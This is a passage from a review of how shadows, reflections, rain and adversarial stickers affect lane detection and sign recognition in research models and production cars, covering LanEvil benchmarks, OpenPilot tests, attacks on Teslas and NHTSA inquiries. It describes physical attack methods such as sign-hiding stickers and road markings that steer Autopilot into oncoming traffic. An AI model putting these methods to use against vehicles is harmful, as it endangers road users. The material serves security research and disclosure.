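Shadows lower average accuracy more than any other illusion, which supports Zhang and colleagues' description of them as the most disruptive. But they lower it by only a quarter of a point more than reflections do, and reflections lower the F1-score more. The results for individual detectors make the ranking look even weaker.

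| Detector | Accuracy lost: shadow | Accuracy lost: reflection | F1 in shadow scenes, without → with | F1 in reflection scenes, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneFormer | 7.21 | 7.52 | 90.2% → 76.4% | 84.7% → 69.5% |
| CLRNet | 6.27 | 7.05 | 88.0% → 74.4% | 82.3% → 67.8% |
| GANet | 9.58 | 10.02 | 89.3% → 73.5% | 83.0% → 65.3% |
| LaneATT | 6.59 | 7.59 | 60.4% → 48.2% | 53.2% → 38.8% |
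| BezierLaneNet | 9.54 | 5.87 | 50.9% → 41.4% | 45.9% → 37.1% |
| SCNN | 4.95 | 4.16 | 49.4% → 34.9% | 46.9% → 34.7% |
| UFLD | 6.27 | 6.42 | 36.3% → 26.2% | 30.8% → 20.0% |

Reflections reduced accuracy more than shadows did for five of the seven detectors. Shadows caused a larger drop on average mainly because of BezierLaneNet, and without that detector, the average drop would be larger for reflections. On CULane, every detector also scores lower on dazzle than on shadow, which suggests that reflections deserve at least as much attention as shadows. The published averages combine reflections from the sun, street lights and vehicles, so they do not show which type does the most harm.

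A detector that loses little accuracy is not necessarily robust. Averaged over all illusions, SCNN lost the least accuracy of the seven detectors, but it started from a low level. Its overall F1-score fell from 49.2 to 37.7 percent, or by nearly a quarter, while LaneFormer's fell from 86.1 to 75.7 percent, or by about an eighth. LaneFormer still scored higher with the illusions than SCNN did without them.

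### What the averages hide

The losses increase sharply with severity. At level 1, detectors lost an average of 2.51 points of accuracy and 6.94 points of F1-score. At level 5, they lost an average of 19.07 and 33.89 points.

Given these figures, severe illusions must be a small part of the benchmark. If detectors lost at least 2.51 points on every altered image and 19.07 on level-5 images, an overall average loss of 5.27 means that at most one altered image in six was level 5. A larger share would have raised the average loss even with the same detectors. The average therefore depends on the mix of images the researchers chose, which is not tied to how often drivers encounter each kind of shadow or reflection.

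An average loss of 5 percentage points can also come from very different failures. A detector could lose 5 percent of the lane points in every image, which would rarely affect the steering. Or it could lose all the points in one image out of 20 and none in the others. If those bad images were consecutive, the car could leave its lane.

The researchers also tested pairs of illusions in a small pilot with 100 images per pair. GANet lost an average of 8.9 points of accuracy with two illusions and 7.5 with one. With both shadows and reflections present, it lost 9.2 points, which is less than it lost to either one alone in the main test, probably because the pilot images were milder or otherwise different. The pilot therefore does not show how shadows and reflections interact.

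### How far the simulated results carry over

Zhang and colleagues trained all seven detectors only on simulated images without the designed illusions. A manufacturer's training data would normally include plenty of shadows, so a commercial detector might lose less accuracy than these did.

The researchers give several reasons to trust the simulation. A hundred people rated the naturalness of its images at 3.89 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for real photographs. A LaneATT detector trained only on the simulated images reached an F1-score of 69.3 percent on CULane's real photographs, not far below the 76.7 percent reached by a version trained on CULane. Further training on just 100 real images raised the simulation-trained detector's score to 74.0 percent.

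Training on real images and testing on simulated ones worked less well. The version trained on CULane fell to 56.0 percent on the LanEvil test images, and a version trained on TuSimple, a dataset of highway scenes, fell from 96.8 to 48.3 percent. These losses of 21 and 48 points include the effect of the illusions, but illusions lowered the score of a detector trained in the simulator by only about 10 points. Most of the loss probably comes from differences between simulated and real images, or between kinds of road.

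More direct evidence comes from 1,400 real images of the same 14 types of illusion, which the researchers selected from their own recordings on highways and city streets. Compared with ordinary frames from those recordings, the accuracy of a LaneATT detector trained on TuSimple fell by 13.55 points in shadow, 12.84 with reflections, 8.61 with traffic obstructions and 7.48 with road damage. The losses for shadow and reflection are about twice LaneATT's losses in the simulator.

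The problem therefore does not seem to be an artifact of the simulator. But the researchers picked these frames because they contained an illusion, so the figures apply to conspicuous cases rather than an average drive. The detector was also trained on highway scenes, while some of the test images came from city streets. The comparison with ordinary frames controls for only part of that mismatch.

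### Vision-language models

For LanEvil++, Zhang and colleagues also tested four vision-language driving models: DriveLM, Dolphins and two versions of OmniDrive. Each model received six-frame clips and answered questions about the lane, the traffic and the right action. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the questions and expected answers, and human experts revised them. ChatGPT scored how closely each response matched the expected answer, on a scale up to 100.

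This score fell by an average of only 2.03 points. Shadows lowered it by 0.56 points, road damage by 1.16, reflections by 2.85 and traffic obstructions by 3.26. (The article's text gives 3.51 for obstructions, which does not match the average of its results.) At the highest severity, the average loss was 9.11 points.

Lane detectors and language models are tested on different tasks, so their scores don't show that language models are better at ignoring shadows. A lane detector has to place each point of a line within 20 pixels. A language model can correctly answer that the car should stay in its lane without knowing exactly where the lines are, and some of the questions are about the weather or other vehicles. The researchers also fine-tuned the language models on LanEvil++, although they describe this part of the benchmark as a test set only, so the models' scores may be too high.

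### When the detector steers

Zhang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests of OpenPilot in eight of the simulated scenes, two for each kind of illusion, and repeated each test five times. The car started 5 to 10 metres before the illusion, with a speed limit of 45 mph. They counted a test as a failure if, within 2.5 seconds, the car moved sideways by more than 0.285 metres, the distance that Sato and colleagues had calculated for leaving a lane on a local road.

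With road damage, OpenPilot failed this test in 92.31 percent of frames, and in one scene tyre marks led it into a wall. This is surprising, because road damage had reduced the lane detectors' accuracy the least. The choice of two scenes per category or the short run-up could explain it. At 45 mph, a car covers 5 to 10 metres in a quarter to half a second, which gives OpenPilot little time to settle on the real lines. The article gives no failure rate for the same roads without damage, so it's hard to say how much the damage contributed.

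The 2024 version also included Apollo, an automated driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo tends to stop the car when there is a line across its path, so Zhang and colleagues counted stops instead of sideways movement. Apollo stopped in six of the eight scenes.

LMDrive, a driving system built on a vision-language model, had a failure rate of 77.5 percent with illusions and 11.25 percent without them. In one scene, the shadow of a rail led it to crash at the roadside. It is unclear what the percentages count, because five runs in each of eight scenes make 40 runs, and 11.25 percent of 40 is 4.5. Even so, the large gap suggests that a small loss in a question-and-answer test is a poor guide to how a language-based system will drive.

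Zhang and colleagues then built four small routes on a tabletop and drove two robots along them, with and without illusions. They created the illusions with shadows from adjustable lamps and patches that imitated road damage. A JetBot, a two-wheeled robot steered by LaneATT, completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. A four-wheeled LIMO robot steered by vision-language models completed 23 of 40 without illusions and 4 of 40 with them.

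These are large effects in a physical closed loop, but the robots had much cruder controls than a car. The JetBot moved at 0.2 metres a second and chose only between left, right and straight ahead, once every half second. Nothing in this design smooths out a single wrong decision, whereas OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can change. The LIMO also failed 17 of its 40 runs with no illusion present.

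For the 2024 version, the researchers also drove a real car with driver assistance through a shadow and saw its steering deviate noticeably. A confidentiality agreement prevents them from naming the car, which was not yet on sale, so nobody else can check this result.

### Evidence from real roads and under bridges

None of the four shadow types in LanEvil is an overpass, and its reported results do not isolate the exposure problem that a bridge causes. The closest evidence concerns tunnels. The lane detector in *Vision-Based Robust Lane Detection and Tracking under Different Challenging Environmental Conditions* (2022) failed where the edges of a tunnel formed lines that resembled lane markings. The shape of the edges caused this failure, not exposure, and the paper gives it as an example without a rate. Complaints about phantom braking under bridges concern braking, so they do not show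 how lane detection performs there.

Recordings from production cars include wet roads and bridges but do not isolate their effects. Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLKA*, drove rental cars around Tampa, Florida, in the summer of 2024, in conditions including heavy rain, glare, bridges and tunnels. They found that faint markings and low contrast with the pavement made lane keeping less reliable. A later release, also called *OpenLKA* (2025), extends the data to 389.1 hours from 62 car models. A related analysis, *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025), found that most failures under difficult conditions involved faded markings, low contrast or sharp curves. Poor light or bad weather made faded markings much more troublesome. This fits the contrast formula, because a worn line has less contrast to lose before it disappears.

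The duration of a disturbance may matter as much as its strength. At 65 mph, a car passes under a bridge 15 metres wide in about half a second. In the road-patch experiments, OpenPilot needed nearly a second of errors in the same direction to leave its lane, so a car on a straight road should usually clear a short bridge before it drifts far. The shadow of a guard rail can run beside the lane for hundreds of metres, which gives a false line much more time to affect the steering.

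## Tests on cars sold to the public

Researchers working with YOLO or OpenPilot can run the network on any image and inspect every box or line it returns. When they test a car from a dealer, they can usually only drive it past an altered sign and watch the dashboard. But this test includes whatever the manufacturer has built around the network, which experiments on research models leave out.

### Four cars on a parking roof

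Wang and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they borrowed or rented. They say the four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but under an agreement with the manufacturers they do not reveal which of the five they left out. Car 1 recognized stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognized speed limits, and Car 2 recognized both.

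Wang and colleagues focused on hiding attacks and chose three published ones that had already transferred between research detectors in physical tests. These were the 2018 version of RP2 by Eykholt and colleagues, an attack by Zhao and colleagues, and one by Jia and colleagues. None of the three teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers.

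To check the copies, they repeated the original tests on the same target models. The copies hid the sign in 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 percent of frames, compared with 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 percent in the original papers. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain the results that follow.

The researchers computed each of the three attacks against two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, producing six altered versions of each sign. Five combinations of car and sign made 30 tests, and they drove each one three times.

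The drives took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, in 25,000 to 30,000 lux of light. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away to detect even an unaltered one, and approached at 5 mph. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs on every drive.

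Of the 30 tests, 28 showed no effect. In each of the other two, the attack hid the stop sign from Car 2 on all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for attacks transferred between research models.

| Car | Sign | Attacks that worked | Car remembers a sign for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
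| Car 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work on a real car. RP2 had transferred in only 18.9 percent of frames in its original test, yet the version computed against Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from Car 2 every time. The attack by Jia and colleagues had transferred in 89.8 percent of frames and reportedly succeeded on a production car, but it failed on all 30 drives here. Results also depended on the substitute model. RP2 failed on Car 2 when computed against YOLO v5, whereas the attack by Zhao and colleagues worked only when computed against YOLO v5.

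The figure of 6.67 percent applies to an attacker who picks one of these attacks without knowing which car will come along. It understates the risk from an attacker who targets one car model and can test several attacks on it first. Two of the six stop-sign attacks worked reliably on Car 2, and the full set of tests took the researchers a little over two hours per car. They reported their results to all four manufacturers.

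The gap between 6.67 and 51.6 percent also exists partly because the original papers counted frames, while Wang and colleagues counted approaches to a sign.

Three drives per test is a small sample, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. The researchers think more drives would have changed little, because each drive already gives the car many chances to detect the sign and the three results in a test never differed. They also note that 30 drives per test would take at least 10 hours for each car, during which the light would change completely.

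The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is the combined market share of all five brands on their list, including one they did not test. The researchers also assume that all of a brand's cars behave like the single model tested, so the true share could be much lower.

### A sign the car remembers

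Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars kept detected signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, displayed a sign beside the road ahead for one or three seconds, and took it away. After waiting 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had been.

Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there. Car 2 kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the empty spot, and all three displayed the speed limit as they passed that spot. This happened in every trial, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary tracking could not last that long, so these cars must have stored the sign's type and position. Car 1 no longer had the stop sign stored after 20 seconds.

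This spatial memorization makes sense in normal traffic, where a truck can block the view of a sign just before the car reaches it. It also means that a hiding attack has to work whenever the car could detect and store the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

The size of this effect is easiest to calculate if we assume that a car has n independent chances to detect a sign and that an attack works with probability p each time. The share of drives on which it succeeds is then:

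hiding attack: pⁿ

appearing attack: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 chances, an attack that hides a sign 95 percent of the time at each moment keeps it hidden on only 36 percent of drives (0.95²⁰). The first RP2 stickers fooled a classifier in 84.8 percent of frames from a moving car, although they changed the sign's class and did not hide it. A hiding attack with that success rate would work on about 4 percent of drives. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, so even a 5 percent success rate at each moment creates a false sign on 64 percent of drives (1 − 0.95²⁰).

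Real camera frames are not independent, because two pictures taken a twentieth of a second apart are almost identical. A sticker that works in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, an attack works either throughout a drive or not at all. A hiding attack with a 95 percent success rate per frame would then hide the sign on 95 percent of drives, and an appearing attack with a 5 percent rate would succeed on 5 percent. Results for a real car with this kind of memory should fall between this extreme and the case of independent frames.

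### Converting frames into approaches

Sticker attacks also work less well at certain distances, which an average over all frames hides. Wang and colleagues therefore measured success separately for each distance range and combined the results in a new formula.

Let d be the distance over which the car can normally detect the sign, v its speed, and t the shortest time it needs to detect a sign and store it. The car covers v × t metres in that time, so the approach contains m = d / (v × t) stretches in which it could store the sign. If f₁ to fₙ are the shares of frames in which an attack works in n equal distance ranges, the estimated success rates per approach are:

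SysHA (hiding) = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

SysAA (appearing) = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

The exponent m/n adjusts for the difference between the number of ranges measured and the number of stretches in which the car could store the sign.

The RP2 attack shows how failing at a few distances can sharply lower success over a whole approach. In a white-box test on YOLO v2, the rebuilt stickers hid a stop sign in 41.8 percent of frames at 0 to 5 metres, 10.0 percent at 5 to 10 metres, 23.8 percent at 10 to 15 metres, 65.4 percent at 15 to 20 metres and nearly every frame beyond that. The six shares average 56.8 percent, and their product is 0.0065. If the car is travelling at 30 mph and needs one second to store a sign, the last 30 metres contain 2.2 one-second stretches. Raising the product to the power of 2.2/6, or 0.37, gives a success rate of about 15 percent of approaches.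 If the car needs only half a second, the rate drops to about 2 percent.

Wang and colleagues knew from the parked-car test that one second was enough, but they had not tried anything shorter. So they averaged the formula over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The table shows the results for hiding attacks on a stop sign. The transfer columns are averages over six other research detectors.

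| Attack | White-box: frames | White-box: approaches | Transfer: frames | Transfer: approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Only the attack by Zhao and colleagues remains fairly effective in the white-box test, because it has no distance range in which it usually fails. The attack by Jia and colleagues was ineffective overall because it worked in just 3.1 percent of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

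RP2 and the attack by Jia and colleagues have higher success rates per approach on other detectors than on the ones they were designed for. Averaging may explain this. If a sticker hides the sign from one of six detectors on nearly every approach and never hides it from the other five, its average success rate is about 17 percent. The tests on real cars produced a similar pattern, with attacks succeeding every time against one function and never against the rest.

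For appearing attacks, the estimates move in the opposite direction. A poster by Zhao and colleagues worked in 29.1 percent of frames in the white-box test, which the formula converts to 87.6 percent of approaches. On other detectors, the figures were 31.7 and 64.2 percent. The hiding attack therefore looks stronger than the appearing attack per frame but weaker per approach. In another test, a refinement meant to make a false sign work over more distances raised its success rate from 67.6 to 82.8 percent of frames, but only from 98.2 to 100 percent of approaches.

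These calculations use research models because Wang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on the four cars. The formulas also treat the share of fooled frames as the chance that an attack works for a whole stretch. But a car might store a sign only after detecting it in several consecutive frames. Scattered misses could then keep the car from storing a real sign, and scattered false detections might never make it store a sign that isn't there.

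### Remembered, but perhaps too late

An attack counts as a failure if the car displays the stop sign before passing it, even if the car detects the sign only 8 metres away. But a car at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to brake to a stop, according to the braking distance Zhao and colleagues cite, and that excludes the driver's reaction time.

If we apply the hiding formula only to distances beyond 15 metres, RP2's success rate in the white-box test rises from 15 to 85 percent of approaches at 30 mph, with one second needed to store a sign. With half a second, it rises from 2 to 73 percent. The stickers usually fail in the end, but often only when the car is already close to the sign. Memory protects much better against a missed speed limit, because the car needs to know a new limit only when it reaches the sign.

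The low test speed may have made the cars look more robust than they would be on the road. At 5 mph, a car takes more than 20 seconds to cover 50 metres, so it has far more chances to store the sign than it would in traffic. If an attack works in 80 percent of frames at every distance and the car needs one second to store a sign, then by the formula the attack hides the sign on 5 percent of approaches at 5 mph and 61 percent at 30 mph. Some of the 28 attacks that failed on the parking roof might therefore work at normal speed. The two that succeeded are more impressive because they kept the sign hidden through such a slow approach.

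### Why did most of the attacks fail?

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason for the low success rate. It cannot be the only one, because none of the six attacks worked on Car 1, which had no such memory. Memorization also doesn't always protect a car, since two attacks hid the stop sign from Car 2, which did have it.

The networks in the cars may differ too much from YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. In that case, most of the stickers would have had little effect in any frame, and there would have been no errors for memory to correct. The dashboard would display the right sign whether the stickers had little effect or memory corrected the errors. Researchers could learn more by parking the car at several distances from an altered stop sign and checking whether it ever detects the sign. They can rule out help from maps because they had put up the signs temporarily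 on a roof, where no map would include them.

Wang and colleagues could not explain why Car 2 was so vulnerable. They speculate that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that the system may still use an older type of network. The attacks did not hide the speed limit sign from Car 2, which might mean that the car handles stop signs and speed limit signs differently.

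This memory makes hiding attacks easier to defend against, because a defence has to restore detection for only part of the car's approach, although for a stop sign it should be an early part. Appearing attacks become harder to defend against, because the defence has to work for the whole approach.

An attack that makes a car mistake one sign for another is harder to assess, because the result depends on which reading the car keeps when two conflict. If the car keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from far away. If it keeps the latest, an attack on a speed limit sign has to work just before the car passes the sign. Wang and colleagues left this question to future studies.

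In February 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee showed that a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign made two Teslas from 2016, a Model S and a Model X, read it as 85 mph. With a cruise control function that adopted the detected limit, the car began to speed up, and the driver had to brake. The cars had a camera system from Mobileye, which responded that a person could also misread the altered sign. The objection is fair because the tape changed the shape of a numeral, but a person who read "85" would probably find it odd on an ordinary street, while the car accepted it. A newer Mobileye camera did not make the mistake in McAfee's limited tests, and Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras in its newer cars.

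### Road stickers and Tesla Autopilot

The best-known test of lane detection in a production car is *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The lab used a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software 2018.6.1. Autopilot is Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance system, and its Autosteer function keeps the car in its lane.

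Unlike Wang and colleagues, the lab could partly see inside the system, because it had discovered a security flaw that gave it full control of the Autopilot computer. The researchers could replace a camera image just before it reached the network and then read the lane lines that the network detected. They used this access only to develop the attacks, and the altered road also works on a car that nobody has hacked.

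The network was still a black box to the researchers, because Tesla had compiled parts of it into a form they could not read and had converted its calculations from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers. They therefore had no gradients to follow, and each attempt took at least a second. Whether an attacker can reverse-engineer a car's software is disputed, and in this case even a specialist lab with full control of the computer did not achieve a white-box attack. The lab could, however, test many images automatically, which is much more than an outsider who sees only the dashboard can do.

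The researchers first tried to make a lane line disappear. In digital images, strong noise on the left line removed it from the output, but weaker noise had almost no effect. On a real road, patches made the car fail to detect the left line, but the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest patches that worked. They concluded that the lane detection was robust in ordinary conditions, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

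The lab then tried the reverse, making the car detect a line that did not exist, which was much easier. They put a few small stickers on the road at an intersection and let the car drive across in Autosteer mode. The car took the stickers for the continuation of its right lane line. Halfway across, it mistook the left line of its lane for the right one and steered into the lane for oncoming traffic. The lab describes this as a demonstration and gives no success rate.

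The location partly explains the result. Lane lines often stop at an intersection, so there was no real line beside the stickers for the car to follow instead. Sato and colleagues later tested plain white lines on OpenPilot with real lane lines beside them.

In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published in full, Tesla called the lane test "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. This is correct for a Level 2 system if the driver is paying attention, but Tesla's argument relies on the driver to correct the error and doesn't address how to prevent it.

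Tesla also said that it had fixed the main security flaw with updates in 2017 and 2018. That statement concerned a separate demonstration in which the lab steered the car with a wireless gamepad, so it doesn't show that Tesla changed the lane detection. The Register (2019) reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had praised the researchers on Twitter.

The lab also attacked the network that switches on the wipers when it detects water on the windshield. The researchers used particle swarm optimization, which Zhong and colleagues later used to search for harmful shadows. In a digital image, changes that a person could hardly see raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82. For the physical test, the researchers displayed a computed pattern on a television in front of the car, and the wipers started. Tesla replied that drivers would not meet this situation on the road and that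 it was not a safety issue. The wiper test matters less for safety than the lane test, but it shows that this kind of search also works on a network in a production car.

### Sensitive enough to follow a false line

Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, turned the false-line demonstration into an automated method. They drew simulated markings on camera images because placing stickers on a road by hand and checking the car's reaction each time would have taken far too long. They defined the markings in real-world measurements so that they could later reproduce the best ones on the ground, and used a geometric model of the camera to calculate where each marking would appear in the image.

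Jing and colleagues searched for road markings that were as hard to see as possible but made the car detect as clear a lane line as possible. They defined a measure for each of these conflicting goals and compared five search methods, of which particle swarm optimization worked best. They report that the resulting markings, placed on a real road, produced a false lane and misled the car in Autosteer mode.

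This study does not independently confirm the 2019 result, because several of the researchers worked at Keen Security Lab and they tested the same model of car with the same hardware and software versions. The software was about three years old when the study appeared. Together, the two studies provide strong evidence about version 2018.6.1 but little about the software in today's Teslas.

Jing and colleagues argue that the lane detection failed because it was too sensitive, not too weak. This would explain why the lab found it hard to hide a line and easy to create one. Their explanation probably applies more widely, since any car has to follow lines worn down to a few flecks of paint, and small stickers can look much the same in an image. A stricter detector would ignore more false lines but also miss more worn ones.

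A detector can avoid part of this trade-off by using other information. Keen Security Lab found that the car steered using only the lane lines its cameras detected. The lab suggested that a car should recognize and ignore lines that lead into the oncoming lane.

### Lane keeping in artificial rain

Keen Security Lab praised Tesla's lane detection only in ordinary conditions, without rain, snow or strong light. In 2021, the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four cars from the 2020 model year on a closed course, using a device that sprayed water onto the windshield in front of the camera to imitate heavy rain. With their lane-keeping systems on, the cars crossed a lane line in 69 percent of the test runs.

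This failure rate is far higher than the one Wang and colleagues found for stickers on signs, and the failures occurred without an attacker. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a car has to keep detecting its lane, while a car with spatial memorization needs to detect a sign only once.

The AAA tests also covered only one effect of rain on a camera, the blurring and distortion of the whole image by drops and streaks on the windshield. AAA sprayed the windshield and not the road, so its tests largely left out reflections from wet asphalt, which a car in real rain has to handle at the same time. On the Austrian test track, those reflections had caused the biggest losses when combined with a bright lamp.

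## Complaints, investigations and crash records

Tests on production cars involve a few vehicles under conditions the testers choose. Owners' complaints and crash reports cover hundreds of thousands of cars in ordinary traffic over several years. They are harder to interpret, because nobody controlled the conditions and drivers can report only what they noticed.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects these reports and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The agency starts with a preliminary evaluation and, if the problem looks serious, does a more thorough engineering analysis. Two of its inquiries into Tesla are relevant to shadows and glare. One dealt with cars that braked for no apparent reason, and the other deals with cars that kept driving when their cameras had a poor view of the road.

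### The phantom-braking inquiry

*Phantom braking* is braking by a driver-assistance system with no obstacle ahead. On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into phantom braking in 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. The opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), cites 354 complaints from the previous nine months. Drivers using adaptive cruise control or related features reported that their cars had braked suddenly at highway speed, often several times in one trip, but nobody reported a crash.

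The inquiry lasted more than four years. NHTSA signed the closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), on 29 June 2026 and announced the closure on 2 July. By then it put the number of cars at 695,000, up from an estimated 416,000 at the start.

| Date | Owner complaints to NHTSA so far |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 |
| 16 February 2022 | 314 (354 in the opening document) |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 |
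| 29 June 2026 | 1,182 |

NHTSA does not explain the two figures for February 2022. Its final list of complaint numbers omits some from the opening list, so the agency probably dropped a few complaints after reviewing them.

The closing document lists 25,731 reports that Tesla had received, about 22 times the number of owner complaints to NHTSA, and 25,900 reports in total without duplicates. Complaints to the regulator are therefore a poor measure of how often the braking occurred.

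In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, which is hard braking but less than half of what a car can reach in an emergency stop on a dry road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

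NHTSA closed the inquiry because the hazard appeared low and complaints had nearly stopped. It also found that the braking had not shortened the distance to following cars enough to cause a collision. That distance depends on the driver behind. Suppose a Tesla travelling at 70 mph slows to 50 mph over two seconds and stays at that speed. A car following two seconds behind, or 63 metres, would hit it about eight seconds after the braking began if its driver did nothing. A car half a second behind would hit it in less than three seconds.

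NHTSA wrote that the closure did not rule out a safety-related defect in the cars, and it reserved the right to act later.

### Did the software updates solve it?

In February and March 2022, Tesla released two updates aimed at unexpected braking. NHTSA later counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before it closed its investigation. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) compared these counts with about 300 reports when the investigation opened, but the 300 is a running total, not a count for one year.

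The updates probably helped, but the timing makes it hard to tell how much. Complaints more than doubled in the eleven weeks after the inquiry opened, while Tesla was sending out the updates. Some may have described earlier events, and news of the inquiry must have prompted some owners to write. NHTSA noted that complaints had risen and fallen with public events such as a 2021 recall, the opening of the inquiry and media coverage. As coverage faded, owners who had grown used to the problem had less reason to report it.

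The counts also cover only cars from model years 2021 and 2022. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA also asked Tesla for data on newer Model 3 and Model Y cars, but its closing document gives no results for them. The three incidents for 2026 would not include a 2025 Model Y that braked for no reason.

The same letter refers to 148 video clips from one of Tesla's investigations that turned out to show "false positive slowdowns". So in at least some cases, the car braked when there was no real hazard. NHTSA asked how hard and for how long the car had braked in each clip, but did not publish the answers.

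### The overpass-shadow explanation

Drivers often suggest that a car brakes because it mistakes the shadow of an overpass for an obstacle. In its closing document, NHTSA wrote that many complaints described sunny conditions and shadows on a fast road, which partly supports the idea that shadows are involved. The agency did not give a count of these complaints, mention overpasses or name a cause.

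Nobody can tell whether shadows raised the risk without knowing how often the cars drove through them without incident. If 70 percent of highway driving took place in sunshine, about 70 percent of complaints would mention sunshine even if it had no effect. Drivers also look for an explanation when a car brakes on an empty road, and a shadow may be the only one they can find.

Radar is another possible cause of phantom braking. A typical car radar measures distance and speed well but height poorly, so the echo from a bridge overhead can resemble that from a vehicle stopped in the lane. At a computer vision conference in June 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, used braking at an overpass as an example of the problems radar caused, and argued that cameras alone did better. Elon Musk had said a month earlier that removing the radar would solve phantom braking, according to Not Tesla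 App's *NHTSA is asking Tesla for more information after 'phantom braking' complaints*.

The complaints that prompted the inquiry do not fit that prediction. Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA dates the rise in complaints to November of that year. Cars that do not use radar cannot brake for radar echoes, although some 2021 cars were built with radar. Echoes could therefore explain individual incidents, but they are unlikely to explain the increase.

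NHTSA wrote that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone, but it did not conclude that removing the radar had caused the braking. The removal might have contributed, because radar can also confirm that the road ahead is clear when a camera image is ambiguous. However, Tesla was changing its software at the same time, and the publicity began soon afterwards.

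An error in map or speed-limit data could also slow a car near a bridge. If the car wrongly places itself on the smaller road that crosses the highway, it might adopt that road's lower limit. The three explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | When the car should brake | What NHTSA's documents contain |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Only in sunshine, and at certain times of day | Many complaints mention sun and shadows |
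| Radar echo from a bridge | At the same bridges, day and night, in cars that use radar | Complaints rose after Tesla began removing radar |
| Map or speed-limit error | At the same places in any weather | No mention as a cause |

In a May 2022 letter, NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla how it had tested its system on metal bridges and with shadow patterns and glare on the horizon. The investigators evidently thought these conditions might matter, but their question is not evidence that any of the conditions caused the braking. They also asked which "target" each car had detected when it braked. The answers could show what went wrong in many cases, since braking for a supposed vehicle is a different error from adopting a false speed limit. NHTSA repeated the request in 2024 but did not report what the cars had detected in its closing document.

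Even if shadows caused them, these incidents would differ from the lane-detection failures in the benchmarks. The cars in the complaints slowed down and stayed in their lanes, so they would have had to mistake the shadow for an obstacle. Lane-detection scores do not measure that kind of error.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

The second inquiry concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla feature that steers, brakes and follows a route on city streets and highways. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system. It uses only cameras to detect the road and other traffic.

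NHTSA opened this inquiry on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) reports that a Tesla killed a pedestrian in one of them and that someone was injured in another. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million cars when it opened.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of FSD collisions in reduced visibility to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency had by then identified nine crashes and planned to examine six more incidents that might be related. NHTSA has not published how many of the nine involved glare rather than fog or dust.

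The analysis focuses on *degradation detection*, which should recognize when the cameras have a poor view and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this feature when it switched to using only cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not recognize the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. At 65 mph, a car covers 73 metres in the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allowed for a driver to react, so a last-moment warning is of little use. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

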